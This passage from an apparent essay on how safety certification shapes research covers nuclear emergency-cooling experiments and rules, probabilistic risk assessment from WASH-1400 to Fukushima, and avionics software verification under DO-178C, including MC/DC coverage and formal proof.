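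The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), the NRC's most expensive research project, could show that. It was a real reactor in Idaho, with a heat output of 50 megawatts, built so that engineers could drain it on purpose. The AEC had planned LOFT in the early 1960s, before the dispute, and then delayed and redesigned it. But the dispute made its results much more important for licensing.

The first large-break test with the nuclear core running took place in December 1978, five years after the rule. The cladding peaked at roughly 515 °C in that test, at about half power, and at about 640 °C in a test at about three-quarters power the following May. Water had briefly returned to the core and cooled the fuel while the reactor was still emptying. Under Appendix K, analysts may not count on this cooling. In 1982 the researchers set up the pumps to prevent most of it, and the cladding still peaked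 at about 800 °C, roughly 400 degrees below the legal limit.

These results were encouraging, but LOFT had its own scaling problem. Its core was less than half as tall as a commercial one and produced less than 2% of the heat. Temperature sensors on the outside of some rods may also have helped cool them. The tests could show that the pessimistic assumptions were wrong for LOFT and that computer codes could reproduce a real accident in a small reactor, but not how emergency water would flow in a vessel several metres wide.

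The United States, Japan and West Germany addressed that question together through the 1980s in the 2D/3D programme, named for flows that vary across a reactor's width as well as along its height. The partners mostly contributed in kind. Japan built two facilities with full-height, electrically heated cores, one a cylinder with about 2,000 rods and the other a slab that reproduced a slice from the centre of a reactor to its edge. West Germany built the Upper Plenum Test Facility in Mannheim, which had a full-size reactor vessel but used injected steam and water in place of a heated core. The United States supplied advanced instruments and computer analysis.

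The German facility came closest to answering the question raised by the Semiscale tests. Emergency water enters the ring-shaped gap between the vessel wall and the core. In a full-size gap, steam rushed up mainly on the side near the break, and water fell on the other side. Much more water got through than the small experiments had suggested, so the effect seen at Semiscale was real but much weaker at full size.

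These experiments showed that safety margins in a large-break accident were usually much bigger than Appendix K implied, often by hundreds of degrees. That conclusion holds best for the reactor types and fuel the researchers tested. It also doesn't show that the AEC was wrong to be pessimistic in 1973, when it had little evidence besides Semiscale.

### The 1988 rule and the 59 runs

In September 1988 the NRC amended the rule to let applicants use this knowledge. They can still follow Appendix K, or they can use a *best-estimate* calculation, which is meant to describe the accident realistically. The Code of Federal Regulations requires them to compare such a calculation with experiments, estimate its uncertainty, and show "a high level of probability" that the reactor stays within the limits. The NRC accepts a probability of 95%.

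The amendment gave owners a financial reason to use the research, because a lower calculated temperature can justify running a reactor at higher power. But they first needed methods that the NRC would accept, and the NRC did not approve Westinghouse's method for large breaks until 1996.

One way to show the 95% is to run the code many times. For each run, the analyst picks a value for every uncertain input, such as the heat left in the fuel or the rate of heat transfer, at random from its likely range. Let *p* be the share of all possible outcomes that stay below the limit. The chance that *n* independent runs all stay below it is *p*^*n*. If *p* were less than 0.95, this chance would be less than 0.95^*n*. To have 95% confidence that *p* is at least 0.95, the analyst therefore needs

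0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05

which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4. With 58 runs the left-hand side is about 0.051, which just misses, and with 59 it is about 0.048. So 59 runs that all stay below the limit are enough.

The number of runs needed does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain, so analysts need 59 whether they vary five quantities or fifty. If a run counts as a pass only when it meets the temperature, oxidation and hydrogen limits together, the same 59 runs cover all three. An analyst who wants to allow for one failure needs 93 runs and must decide this in advance. Adding runs after a failure until the total looks acceptable makes it more likely that an unsafe design passes.

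The 5% chance of exceeding a limit applies only if the pipe breaks. A panel of experts estimated how often pipe breaks of different sizes would happen, and the NRC used their estimates to find the size of break to expect about once in 100,000 years of reactor operation. A 5% chance of exceeding the limit after a break that rare works out to about once in two million years.

However, the calculation covers only the uncertainty the analyst puts into it. All 59 runs use the same code. Suppose the highest result is 1,120 °C, but the code underestimates the peak by 100 degrees because it leaves out a physical process. The true peak would be 1,220 °C, above the limit, and more runs would not reveal the mistake. The result also depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and on picking the right accident to simulate.

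The regulations separately require owners to report errors in the code to the NRC at least once a year, and within 30 days if the errors change the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F. But someone has to find the error first, usually by comparing the code with an experiment or with a different code. Best-estimate calculation made the experiments more important because an owner could no longer rely on a large pessimistic margin to cover errors in the code.

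In 2026 the NRC proposed a further relaxation. For breaks above a certain size, owners who choose the new option could use a best-estimate calculation with no allowance for uncertainty. They could also assume that the plant still has outside electrical power and that no further equipment fails. Owners would still have to show that they could cope with a rupture of the largest pipe, the accident at the centre of the 1970s dispute, but the standard of proof would be much lower. The change relies mainly on experts' estimates of how rarely such pipes break.

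### Brittle cladding and a rule that is still unfinished

The 59 runs also don't test whether the limits themselves are adequate. From the late 1990s, research at Argonne National Laboratory showed that the 17% oxidation limit could be inadequate. The limit was based on experiments with unused cladding, but fuel spends years in a reactor, and owners had begun to leave it there longer. Over those years the cladding slowly corrodes and absorbs hydrogen. In an accident, the hydrogen helps oxygen penetrate the metal beneath the oxide layer, so the cladding can turn brittle well before it reaches 17% oxidation.

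The Federal Register (2014) lists this among several problems that a new rule would have to address. Oxygen can also attack the cladding from the inside. In *breakaway oxidation*, cladding that stays hot long enough loses the protection of its oxide layer and starts to absorb hydrogen quickly, even at temperatures below the legal limit. An analysis that focuses on peak temperature can miss these effects, because they depend on time and the fuel's history.

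The NRC had begun work on a rule before the research was complete. The dates below come from the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | The NRC begins the rulemaking |
| July 2008 | It publishes the regulatory basis |
| March 2012 | Staff submit a proposed rule for approval |
| March 2014 | The NRC publishes the proposal |
| March 2016 | Staff submit a final rule for approval |
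| November 2027 | Estimated publication of the final rule, as of February 2026 |

The NRC's 2014 proposal, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, would have changed the criteria to reflect the new findings. In *Draft Final Rule*, McCree (2016) asked the commissioners to approve the final version. Nearly ten years later, the NRC still had not published it. If the agency meets its own estimate, the rulemaking will have taken more than 24 years, compared with about two for the original rule.

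The NRC probably moved slowly partly because nobody was waiting for the answer. In the early 1970s, by contrast, critics were challenging reactor licences and the AEC needed a rule to defend those licences. When the embrittlement results came out, NRC staff judged that operating reactors had enough margin to continue safely in the meantime. Earlier research had revealed that margin, and it gave the NRC a defensible reason not to hurry. A stricter rule would also have made owners pay for new analyses, whereas the 1988 amendment offered them savings.

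Outsiders have challenged the limits too. The NRC's *Technical Safety Analysis of PRM-50-93/95* examined a 2009 petition from Mark Leyse, who argued that the 2,200 °F limit was not cautious enough. In a later petition, described in a 2025 Federal Register notice, the petitioner asked the NRC to replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a limit on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 1% in a small break and 10% in a large one.

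In July 2026 the embrittlement findings reappeared in the NRC's proposed overhaul of reactor licensing. The NRC would include limits that reflect them in its guidance for owners who choose its new option for emergency cooling. It would also expand error reporting to include code errors that significantly change the calculated oxidation, because cladding that stays hot for longer can become more brittle without reaching a higher peak temperature. But owners would have 60 days instead of 30 to report significant errors.

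The proposal also creates a new research question. Since 1973 the regulator's position has been that fuel pellets should stay inside the cladding during an accident. The new option would let an owner show that some fuel escaping from ruptured rods could still be cooled, which matters to companies that want to keep fuel in reactors for longer. The NRC says that simple bounding calculations may be possible now, but that nobody has yet developed the models and tests for a more detailed analysis or set a limit on how much escaped fuel is acceptable.

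The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the commissioners should review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. He stressed that the new routes would be optional. Unless the NRC also finishes the older, compulsory rule, owners could keep using the 17% limit from 1973.

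## Probabilistic risk assessment and research ahead of the rules

When regulators built the emergency cooling rules around the largest pipe break, they expected a plant that could survive it to survive lesser accidents too. Analysts can check that expectation with *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), in which they list the ways an accident could happen, estimate how often each would occur and how much harm it would do, and rank them. In the first full assessment of American reactors, published in 1975, the large pipe break ranked well below several less dramatic accidents. So the history of PRA is a good test of the claim that certification leads to the research that matters most.

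### Event trees and fault trees

An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a small leak, and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. Each path through the tree is a possible accident. Analysts find how often it would happen by multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probability of each branch along the path.

Suppose a leak occurs once in a thousand years of operation, and either of two pumping systems can keep the fuel cool. Each system fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the leak leads to an accident

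10^-3 × 10^-2 × 10^-2 = 10^-7

times a year, or once in ten million years.

Analysts seldom have enough records of whole systems failing, so they estimate the "once in 100" with a *fault tree*, which works backwards from the failure to its possible causes. Suppose a system fails if its pump does not start (3 times in 1,000 demands), a worker has left a valve shut (5 in 1,000), or it has no electricity (2 in 1,000). Any one of these is enough, so the system fails about 10 times in 1,000 demands, or once in 100.

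The fault trees for the two systems may also show that both use the same electricity supply. Losing that supply would be a *common-cause failure*, a single event that disables several systems meant to back each other up. The chance that both systems fail is then about

0.002 + 0.008² ≈ 0.0021

and the accident happens about 2.1 × 10^-6 times a year, some twenty times as often as before. Adding a third identical system on the same supply barely helps, because the frequency only falls to 2.0 × 10^-6. An analyst who overlooked the shared supply would calculate 10^-9 for the three systems, which is too low by a factor of 2,000. Any risk estimate for frontier AI that multiplies the failure rates of several safeguards could go wrong in the same way.

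The example also shows how PRA can guide research. When two systems share one electricity supply, halving the supply's failure rate lowers the accident frequency by almost half, while halving the rate at which pumps fail to start lowers it by about 1%.

### The Reactor Safety Study

No licensing rule required the 1975 assessment. The AEC began it in the summer of 1972, and its chairman told Congress that the results would inform recommendations on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for accidents, according to a 1979 policy statement by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). AEC officials also wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a one-page history by the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, who covers the subject at length in his book *Safe Enough?* (2021). As early as 1950, a safety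 committee noted that its concerns would disappear if someone could show that the chance of a reactor disaster was one in a million, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Engineers then had too little operating experience and computing power to attempt that calculation.

Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took three years, about 60 people and roughly $4 million. His team adapted event trees and fault trees from work at the Defense Department and NASA. They modelled two plants, one of each main American reactor type. For one plant, the event trees contained about 130,000 possible accidents, most of which the team could discard as physically impossible or too unlikely to matter.

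The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, much higher than the often-quoted one in a million. Large pipe breaks accounted for only about 1 in 200,000. Small leaks and *transients* (ordinary disturbances, such as a loss of outside power, that require the reactor to shut down) contributed more. Human error, testing and maintenance were important causes of failure in roughly half the safety systems. Physicists who reviewed reactor safety at about the same time warned in *Physics Today* that human error might limit how safely reactors could run.

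This ranking suggests that by 1975 another dollar spent on small leaks or operators would have bought more safety than another dollar on large breaks. The research on large breaks wasn't necessarily a waste, though. Large breaks ranked low partly because they are rare, and probably also because the rules had made owners install cooling systems for them.

Rasmussen's team did not press this point. Their list of research suggestions covered the radioactivity released by molten fuel, steam explosions, hot plumes and PRA itself. They mentioned elsewhere that studying human error would be useful, but left it off the list. They wrote that the suggested research was "not regarded as urgent", because they had calculated that the risk was low. A sponsor that wants to show a technology is safe has little reason to look hard for further dangers, and that may have influenced the list.

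### The Lewis committee

The study's executive summary compared reactors with other hazards. In one comparison, 100 reactors were as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people in a given year, counting only early deaths and not later cancers. Critics attacked the calculations, and Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included both past critics and past defenders of the study.

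Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed event trees and fault trees but not the accident probabilities calculated with them. They could not tell whether these were too high or too low, but they were sure the margins of error were "greatly understated". They blamed sparse data, some poor statistics and the difficulty of quantifying common-cause failures.

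Lewis and colleagues gave the example of a fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which disabled several systems that were supposed to be independent. The last four working pressure-relief valves failed after five and a half hours. In an appendix, Rasmussen's team had treated this as a random failure that took five and a half hours on average, which implies a 63% chance (1 − *e*^(−1)) that the valves would have failed sooner. But the four valves had used up their shared supply of compressed air. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that ran out of fuel after 250 miles on a full tank would have about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

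The nuclear industry viewed the numbers more favourably. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies fund, had commissioned its own reviews in 1975 and later claimed that the Lewis committee had found little new. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's average result was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and its error bars too small by a factor of 13. The firm had worked on the original study, so its judgement that the study was too pessimistic deserves some suspicion. Its agreement with Lewis that the error bars were too small is more convincing, because that finding reflected badly on its own work.

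The committee's most important finding for research policy was that the NRC had not acted on the ranking. Three years after the study, the agency's researchers and regulators still gave too little priority to small leaks, transients and human error. Lewis and colleagues recommended using PRA to set research priorities, even where the data were too poor for a trustworthy estimate of overall risk.

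On 18 January 1979 the commissioners accepted the findings, withdrew their endorsement of the executive summary and declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable. But in the same policy statement they supported wider use of PRA, and in the accompanying instructions they raised possible changes to the research programme, including better data on human behaviour. Staff seem to have paid more attention to the criticism than to the support. According to Wellock's history, Tom Murley, who later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

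### Three Mile Island and the move into regulation

The accident at Three Mile Island came ten weeks later and combined two of the dangers that Rasmussen's team had pointed out, a small loss of coolant and operators' mistakes. It also included a common-cause failure like the one in the example above, because workers had left valves shut in both lines of the backup water supply. But operators discovered the shut valves after eight minutes, and this failure probably made little difference.

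The accident casts some doubt on the team's numbers. American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At the team's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2%. At the study's upper bound, about 1 in 3,300, it was still just 11%. One accident is too little evidence to establish the true rate, and the damaged reactor differed from the two that the team had modelled. Still, the result fits the committee's view that the margins of error were too narrow.

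Official investigations of the accident called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing reviews and setting research priorities. The research office then updated the 1975 study with NUREG-1150, an assessment of five plants. This time the Commission wanted a thorough outside review, and the research office set up a special committee for it in June 1989, according to an NRC account.

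In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of PRA in all its regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed, alongside its traditional rules. In 1998 it issued guidance on how a plant owner could use PRA to justify a change to its licence. The NRC will generally consider a change that adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage. It will consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 if the plant's total stays below one in 10,000. This is *risk-informed* licensing, in which the risk estimate is one consideration among several.

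Owners therefore had a reason to pay for better models of their plants, which could bring them cheaper maintenance or more flexible operation. Certification had begun to create demand for PRA about twenty years after research made the method practical. Financial incentives also make optimistic assumptions attractive. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had fought the AEC over emergency cooling, objected that risk studies assumed plant workers made far fewer mistakes than operating experience showed.

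### What the regulator contributed

This history strongly supports doubts that certification directs research well. The techniques came from weapons and space programmes, liability law and public relations prompted the study, and its main finding was that licensing had concentrated on the wrong accidents. An applicant that only had to satisfy the 1973 cooling rule had no reason to fund such research.

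But probably no one else would have paid for the study at that time. The AEC had the money, access to plant designs, and staff who knew those designs in detail. The NRC kept the project going after 1975. EPRI's early work mostly reviewed what the government had already done. Licensing had also helped produce the detailed engineering knowledge the team needed to draw its trees.

These two accounts are compatible. A regulator's research budget paid for the study, but its question did not come from the licensing criteria. Criteria can direct research towards accidents that regulators have already recognised. Finding other kinds of accident takes money that is not tied to the criteria, and the NRC's slow response between 1975 and 1979 shows that even a clear finding may not change the research programme. The programme changed only partly after Three Mile Island, and human factors research was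 neglected in 1986.

### Fukushima

Rasmussen's team judged that floods and tidal waves were unlikely to affect the overall risk, because plants had to meet design requirements for them. That reasoning assumes the requirements are adequate, which a risk assessment should check. Lewis and colleagues listed floods and tsunamis among the events that could cause many failures at once, and argued that the main protection had to be against the events themselves.

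On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the emergency generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down. If the starting event in the earlier example similarly disabled both pumping systems, an accident would be expected once in a thousand years instead of once in ten million.

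An event tree can represent such a flood only if analysts know how often it might happen and what it would damage. Some of the best evidence came from geologists, who had found sand that a tsunami in 869 had carried far inland. In 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a wave could reach more than 15 metres at the site, but it asked for further study instead of building defences. Japanese regulators did not require owners to assess tsunami risk probabilistically, and no rule obliged TEPCO to act on the research that already existed.

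The Fukushima accident also exposed a problem with calculating risk one reactor at a time. Rasmussen's team multiplied the risk for one reactor by 100 to get the yearly chance of an accident somewhere in the United States. That gives a reasonable average, but it does not account for one event damaging several reactors at once and leaving the same workers to deal with all of them. At Fukushima, hydrogen from one damaged reactor apparently exploded in the building of another, which was shut down for maintenance.

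In 2012 the NRC ordered American nuclear plant owners to prepare portable pumps and generators for extreme natural events that disable the installed equipment. This protection does not depend on knowing precisely how often such events occur. The NRC also told owners to reassess their flood and earthquake hazards using current methods, which gave them a regulatory reason to pay for the kind of evidence TEPCO had been free to set aside.

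## Verification methods for avionics software

A reactor analyst can estimate how often a pump will fail from the records of other pumps. An airliner's flight software is harder to assess because it does not wear out. It fails when an input triggers a mistake in the code, so its failure rate depends on mistakes nobody has found yet.

The usual target for an airliner's critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight, or 10^-9 per hour. This is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The target formally excludes software faults, but anyone who puts a program in charge of an aircraft's control surfaces still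 has to argue somehow that it is comparably reliable. Littlewood and Strigini later recalled, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that requirements of this kind had prompted their 1993 paper.

### Three billion hours

The calculation used earlier for air traffic software works for any level of confidence. To show with confidence *C* that a program's average failure rate is no higher than λ per hour, a test with no failures has to last

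*T* = −ln(1 − *C*)/λ

hours. For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so at 10^-9 failures per hour *T* is about 3 billion hours, or some 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running side by side would need 34 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993) looked at possible shortcuts for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In one, testers fix each bug they find, record how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on a small program whose chance of failing on a given input had dropped from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the failure-rate target for an airliner, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years at normal running speed. Results for five other programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

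Littlewood and Strigini explain that the shortcut gains so little because testing tends to expose the most frequent bugs first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also calculated how much confidence a successful test justifies. A tester who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To give even odds on a million hours, the tester would need some other reason for confidence, and the estimate would then depend almost entirely on that reason rather than on the test.

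These results apply to programs that run continuously and have extremely demanding targets. Butler and Finelli assumed ten inputs per second. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can simulate each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time drops from over a million years to about sixteen months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring reliability is possible in at least one useful case. He thinks standards are unlikely to require it because it won't be practical everywhere, so a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

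### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Hardware engineers cope with unreliable parts by installing several of each and using the majority output. Researchers proposed the same approach for software in 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the result that most of the programs produce.

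The arithmetic is very attractive. Suppose three programs each fail on one input in a million. Testing can support that claim, because it takes about three million inputs without a failure, or five weeks at one input per second. The vote goes wrong only when at least two programs fail on the same input. If they fail independently, the probability of that is about

3 × (10^-6)² = 3 × 10^-12

per input, or roughly 10^-8 per hour. Testing the complete system to that level would take over 30,000 years. But the five weeks are enough only if the failures really are independent. Without that assumption, Butler and Finelli point out, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

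Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

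Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Several others, checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Littlewood and Strigini add that programs can fail together even without a shared mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. If one program gets an input wrong, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so the next program is more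 likely to get it wrong too.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* complained that critics had misdescribed the work, which claimed only that the technique's reliability could be well below what the independence assumption predicts, not that the technique was useless. According to Butler and Finelli, experiments by other groups supported this claim. Airbus already used two different programs for the slats and flaps of its A310. When the programs disagreed, the system disconnected and the crew fell back on other procedures, which is a safer use of diversity than multiplying the programs' failure rates to predict reliability.

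An experiment can show that two programs do not fail independently, but it cannot establish their independence at the level an airliner needs. If the programs fail together once in ten million hours, testers would probably have to watch them for more than a thousand years to see it happen.

The idea has recently revived because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. Versions from a single model, or from models trained on much the same code, are probably even less independent than those written by the 27 students.

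### Levels and objectives in place of a failure rate

Butler and Finelli thought regulators could either lower the target to a level that tests can demonstrate or give up measuring whether software meets it, and they liked neither option. In practice, aviation authorities gave up measuring. According to *Design for Validation*, the British CAA certified the Airbus A320, which depended on digital flight controls to an unprecedented degree, although the CAA's head of avionics admitted that the agency could not fully verify the software.

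DO-178B and DO-178C assign software to one of five levels according to the worst outcome its failure could cause, and set objectives for each level. Neither standard requires a failure rate for the software.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives in DO-178C | How much of the code tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | The separate effect of every condition |
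| B | Hazardous, possibly with some deaths or serious injuries | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | No requirement |

An objective might be that the code complies with the design, or that someone has checked the test results. At the higher levels, more of these checks have to be done by someone other than the person who did the work.

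Much of the evidence consists of links between documents, which engineers call *traceability*. Suppose an airliner's spoilers, which are panels on its wings, should open on landing if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear carries the aircraft's weight. Engineers link this requirement to a more detailed one, to the lines of code that implement it, and to the tests that check it. Hemmati, Arefin and Loewen (2018) note that DO-178C requires explicit test cases for every requirement. The links also run backwards, so if an auditor finds a line of code that isn't linked to any requirement, the company has to explain or remove it.

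Traceability lets a regulator check a great deal without knowing how often the software will fail. But it does not show that the requirements themselves are safe, and unsafe requirements were a central problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. It also works poorly for learned components, because nobody can link a single weight in a neural network to a requirement.

Littlewood and Strigini were sceptical of trusting a product because of the process that produced it. Suppose a company has used a method ten times, and all ten programs were reliable enough. For someone with no earlier opinion of the method, the chance that the next program will also be reliable enough is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. That is good for most purposes, but it leaves an 8% chance of falling short. And when the target is one failure in a billion hours, as it is for a new aircraft, nobody can know yet whether the last ten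 programs met it.

### The separate effect of every condition

The requirement in the top row of the table is *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). A *condition* is a true-or-false expression that contains no "and" or "or", and a *decision* is the whole expression that conditions form. A set of tests achieves MC/DC if

- it uses every point where the program can start or finish,
- every decision comes out both true and false,
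- every condition is both true and false at some point, and
- each condition changes the outcome of its decision while the other conditions stay fixed.

The spoiler requirement is a decision with three conditions, A and (B or C). Four tests are enough.

| Test | Armed (A) | Wheels spinning (B) | Weight on gear (C) | Spoilers open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | True | False | Yes |
| FTF | False | True | False | No |
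| TFF | True | False | False | No |
| TFT | True | False | True | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in A and give different outcomes. The same is true of TTF and TFF for B, and of TFF and TFT for C. These four tests replace the eight needed to try every combination. A decision with *n* conditions has 2^*n* combinations but often needs only *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC. With ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

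But all four tests still pass if the programmer makes the easy mistake of misplacing the brackets and writing (A and B) or C. The spoilers would then open when the landing gear carries weight, even if the pilot has not armed them. Choosing FFT instead of FTF would have satisfied MC/DC equally well and caught the mistake.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, use this expression to show the limits of MC/DC. They found that tests that achieve MC/DC are likely to catch an "and" in place of an "or" and usually catch a single wrong variable, but they found no clear pattern for misplaced brackets. They also report a 1999 survey in which 74% of respondents from the aviation software industry called the cost of MC/DC substantial or nearly prohibitive.

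Programmers can reduce the number of tests MC/DC requires without improving the software. For example, they can store the result of "B or C" in a new variable D and then write "A and D". Each line now counts as a separate decision, and three tests (TTF, TFF and FFT) satisfy MC/DC for both. The program behaves as before, but none of the three tests shows that weight on the landing gear (C) can open the spoilers.

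### Faults found and tools built

Companies that complained about MC/DC rarely published data. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) collected data from the software that controls the orientation of HETE-2, a small scientific satellite. They first tested about 6,000 lines of code against the specification. Then they used coverage tools to find what those tests had not exercised, and wrote more tests to cover it.

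Most of the gaps were in code that handles errors, such as a failed sensor. The extra work revealed real faults. The program crashed if a magnetometer reported a bad value. Programmers had also changed how the software recorded whether the solar panels were open, but had not updated every part of the software to match. As a result, the satellite used the wrong figures for its mass distribution once the panels were open. The effect was too small for anyone to notice in the earlier tests.

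However, most of this evidence supports looking for unexercised code in general, and only a little supports MC/DC in particular. One fault was found only because MC/DC required a test of the second condition in an expression, and Dupuy and Leveson judged that it would have done no damage. Testing to the weaker level B requirement would have been enough to find the more important solar panel fault, because the expression happened to contain an "or" rather than an "and".

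Finding and filling the gaps took about 40% of all testing time. Dupuy and Leveson found MC/DC not much harder to achieve than the level B requirement, but only 11% of the decisions in this program contained more than one condition, and the two requirements are identical for the rest. The study, which Dupuy and Leveson admit is one data point, also does not show how many faults the engineers would have found by putting the same effort into something else.

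The requirement has had a much clearer effect on research. When the FAA adopted DO-178B in 1993, engineers had to work out coverage mostly by hand. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) describes how tools gradually automated this work. Commercial products first inserted extra instructions into the source code to record which conditions had taken effect. From 2019, compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, began to do this. GCC, a widely used free compiler, gained the feature in 2024.

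Kvalsvik wrote the GCC version. While the compiler translates a decision, it works out which conditions cannot affect the result on each path. For example, if A is false in the spoiler decision, B and C make no difference. The compiled program then needs only a few extra instructions per condition to record which ones affected the result. GCC measures a slightly looser form of MC/DC, in which other conditions may change between two tests as long as they cannot affect the outcome. For a decision with 16 conditions, this can cut the minimum number of tests from 17 to 8. Earlier research that Kvalsvik cites found the two forms about equally good at finding faults.

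Other researchers try to generate the tests automatically. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) cites attempts using logic solvers, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning. A related paper, *EQ-Robin* (2025), is about generating several minimal test sets for the same decision. Little of this work would exist without DO-178. Most of it makes the requirement cheaper for companies to meet. But in the spoiler example, two sets of the same minimum size differed in whether they caught the mistake, so research on which set to choose would be more useful for safety than research on making the set smaller.

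### Proof in place of tests

A test checks a program on one input, while a proof can cover every input. Suppose a function must keep a rudder command between −25 and 25 degrees. It returns 25 for inputs above 25, −25 for inputs below −25, and any other input unchanged. A tester might try 24, 25, 26 and a few more values. A proof instead covers all inputs in three cases. In the first two, the output is 25 or −25, which is within the limits. In the third, the input is already within the limits, so the output is too.

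In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published rules for proving programs correct. In the late 1970s NASA paid SRI to design a fault-tolerant flight computer, SIFT, and to prove parts of the design correct. But detailed guidance on certification credit for proof came only in 2011, with DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C. Under DO-333, a proof can replace some reviews and tests if the applicant justifies its assumptions and shows that the method is *sound*, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it is false. An applicant who replaces tests with proof must still run some tests on the real hardware, and must show by other means that the code contains nothing the requirements do not call for.

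Airbus turned to formal proof before the supplement came out, using Caveat, a tool developed by the French Atomic Energy Commission that applies Hoare's kind of reasoning to C programs. For each function, an engineer formally specifies what it must do, and Caveat tries to prove that the code always does it. When Caveat cannot finish the proof on its own, the engineer helps. Airbus wanted a tool that its ordinary developers could use, and it wanted proof to replace expensive tests.

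*Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes how Airbus used Caveat on a critical application for the A380. Proof replaced unit testing, in which engineers test one function at a time. The trade publication *Military Embedded Systems* dates this to 2002 and notes that DO-333 documents it as an example.

Astrée, developed at the École normale supérieure in Paris, is instead designed to prove that a C program can never have a *run-time error*, such as dividing by zero or reading beyond the end of an array (Souyris and Delmas, *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*). After such an error, the program's behaviour is undefined.

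Astrée computes a range that is guaranteed to contain every value a variable could take. If *x* lies between 0 and 10, then *x* + 1 lies between 1 and 11, and dividing by it is safe. But the ranges can be too wide. A simple version of the method calculates that *x* − *x* lies between −10 and 10, so *x* − *x* + 1 lies between −9 and 11. Because that range includes zero, the tool warns of a possible division by zero, although the expression always equals 1. An engineer has to investigate each alarm, so a tool that raises thousands is impractical. Astrée gained its precision by specialising in control programs, and Airbus engineers then tuned it until no false alarms remained.

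Astrée's main contribution is evidence that a run-time error will never happen, which no finite number of tests could show. Before such tools, engineers relied on reading the code and trying extreme inputs. Caveat, by contrast, replaces one particular kind of test.

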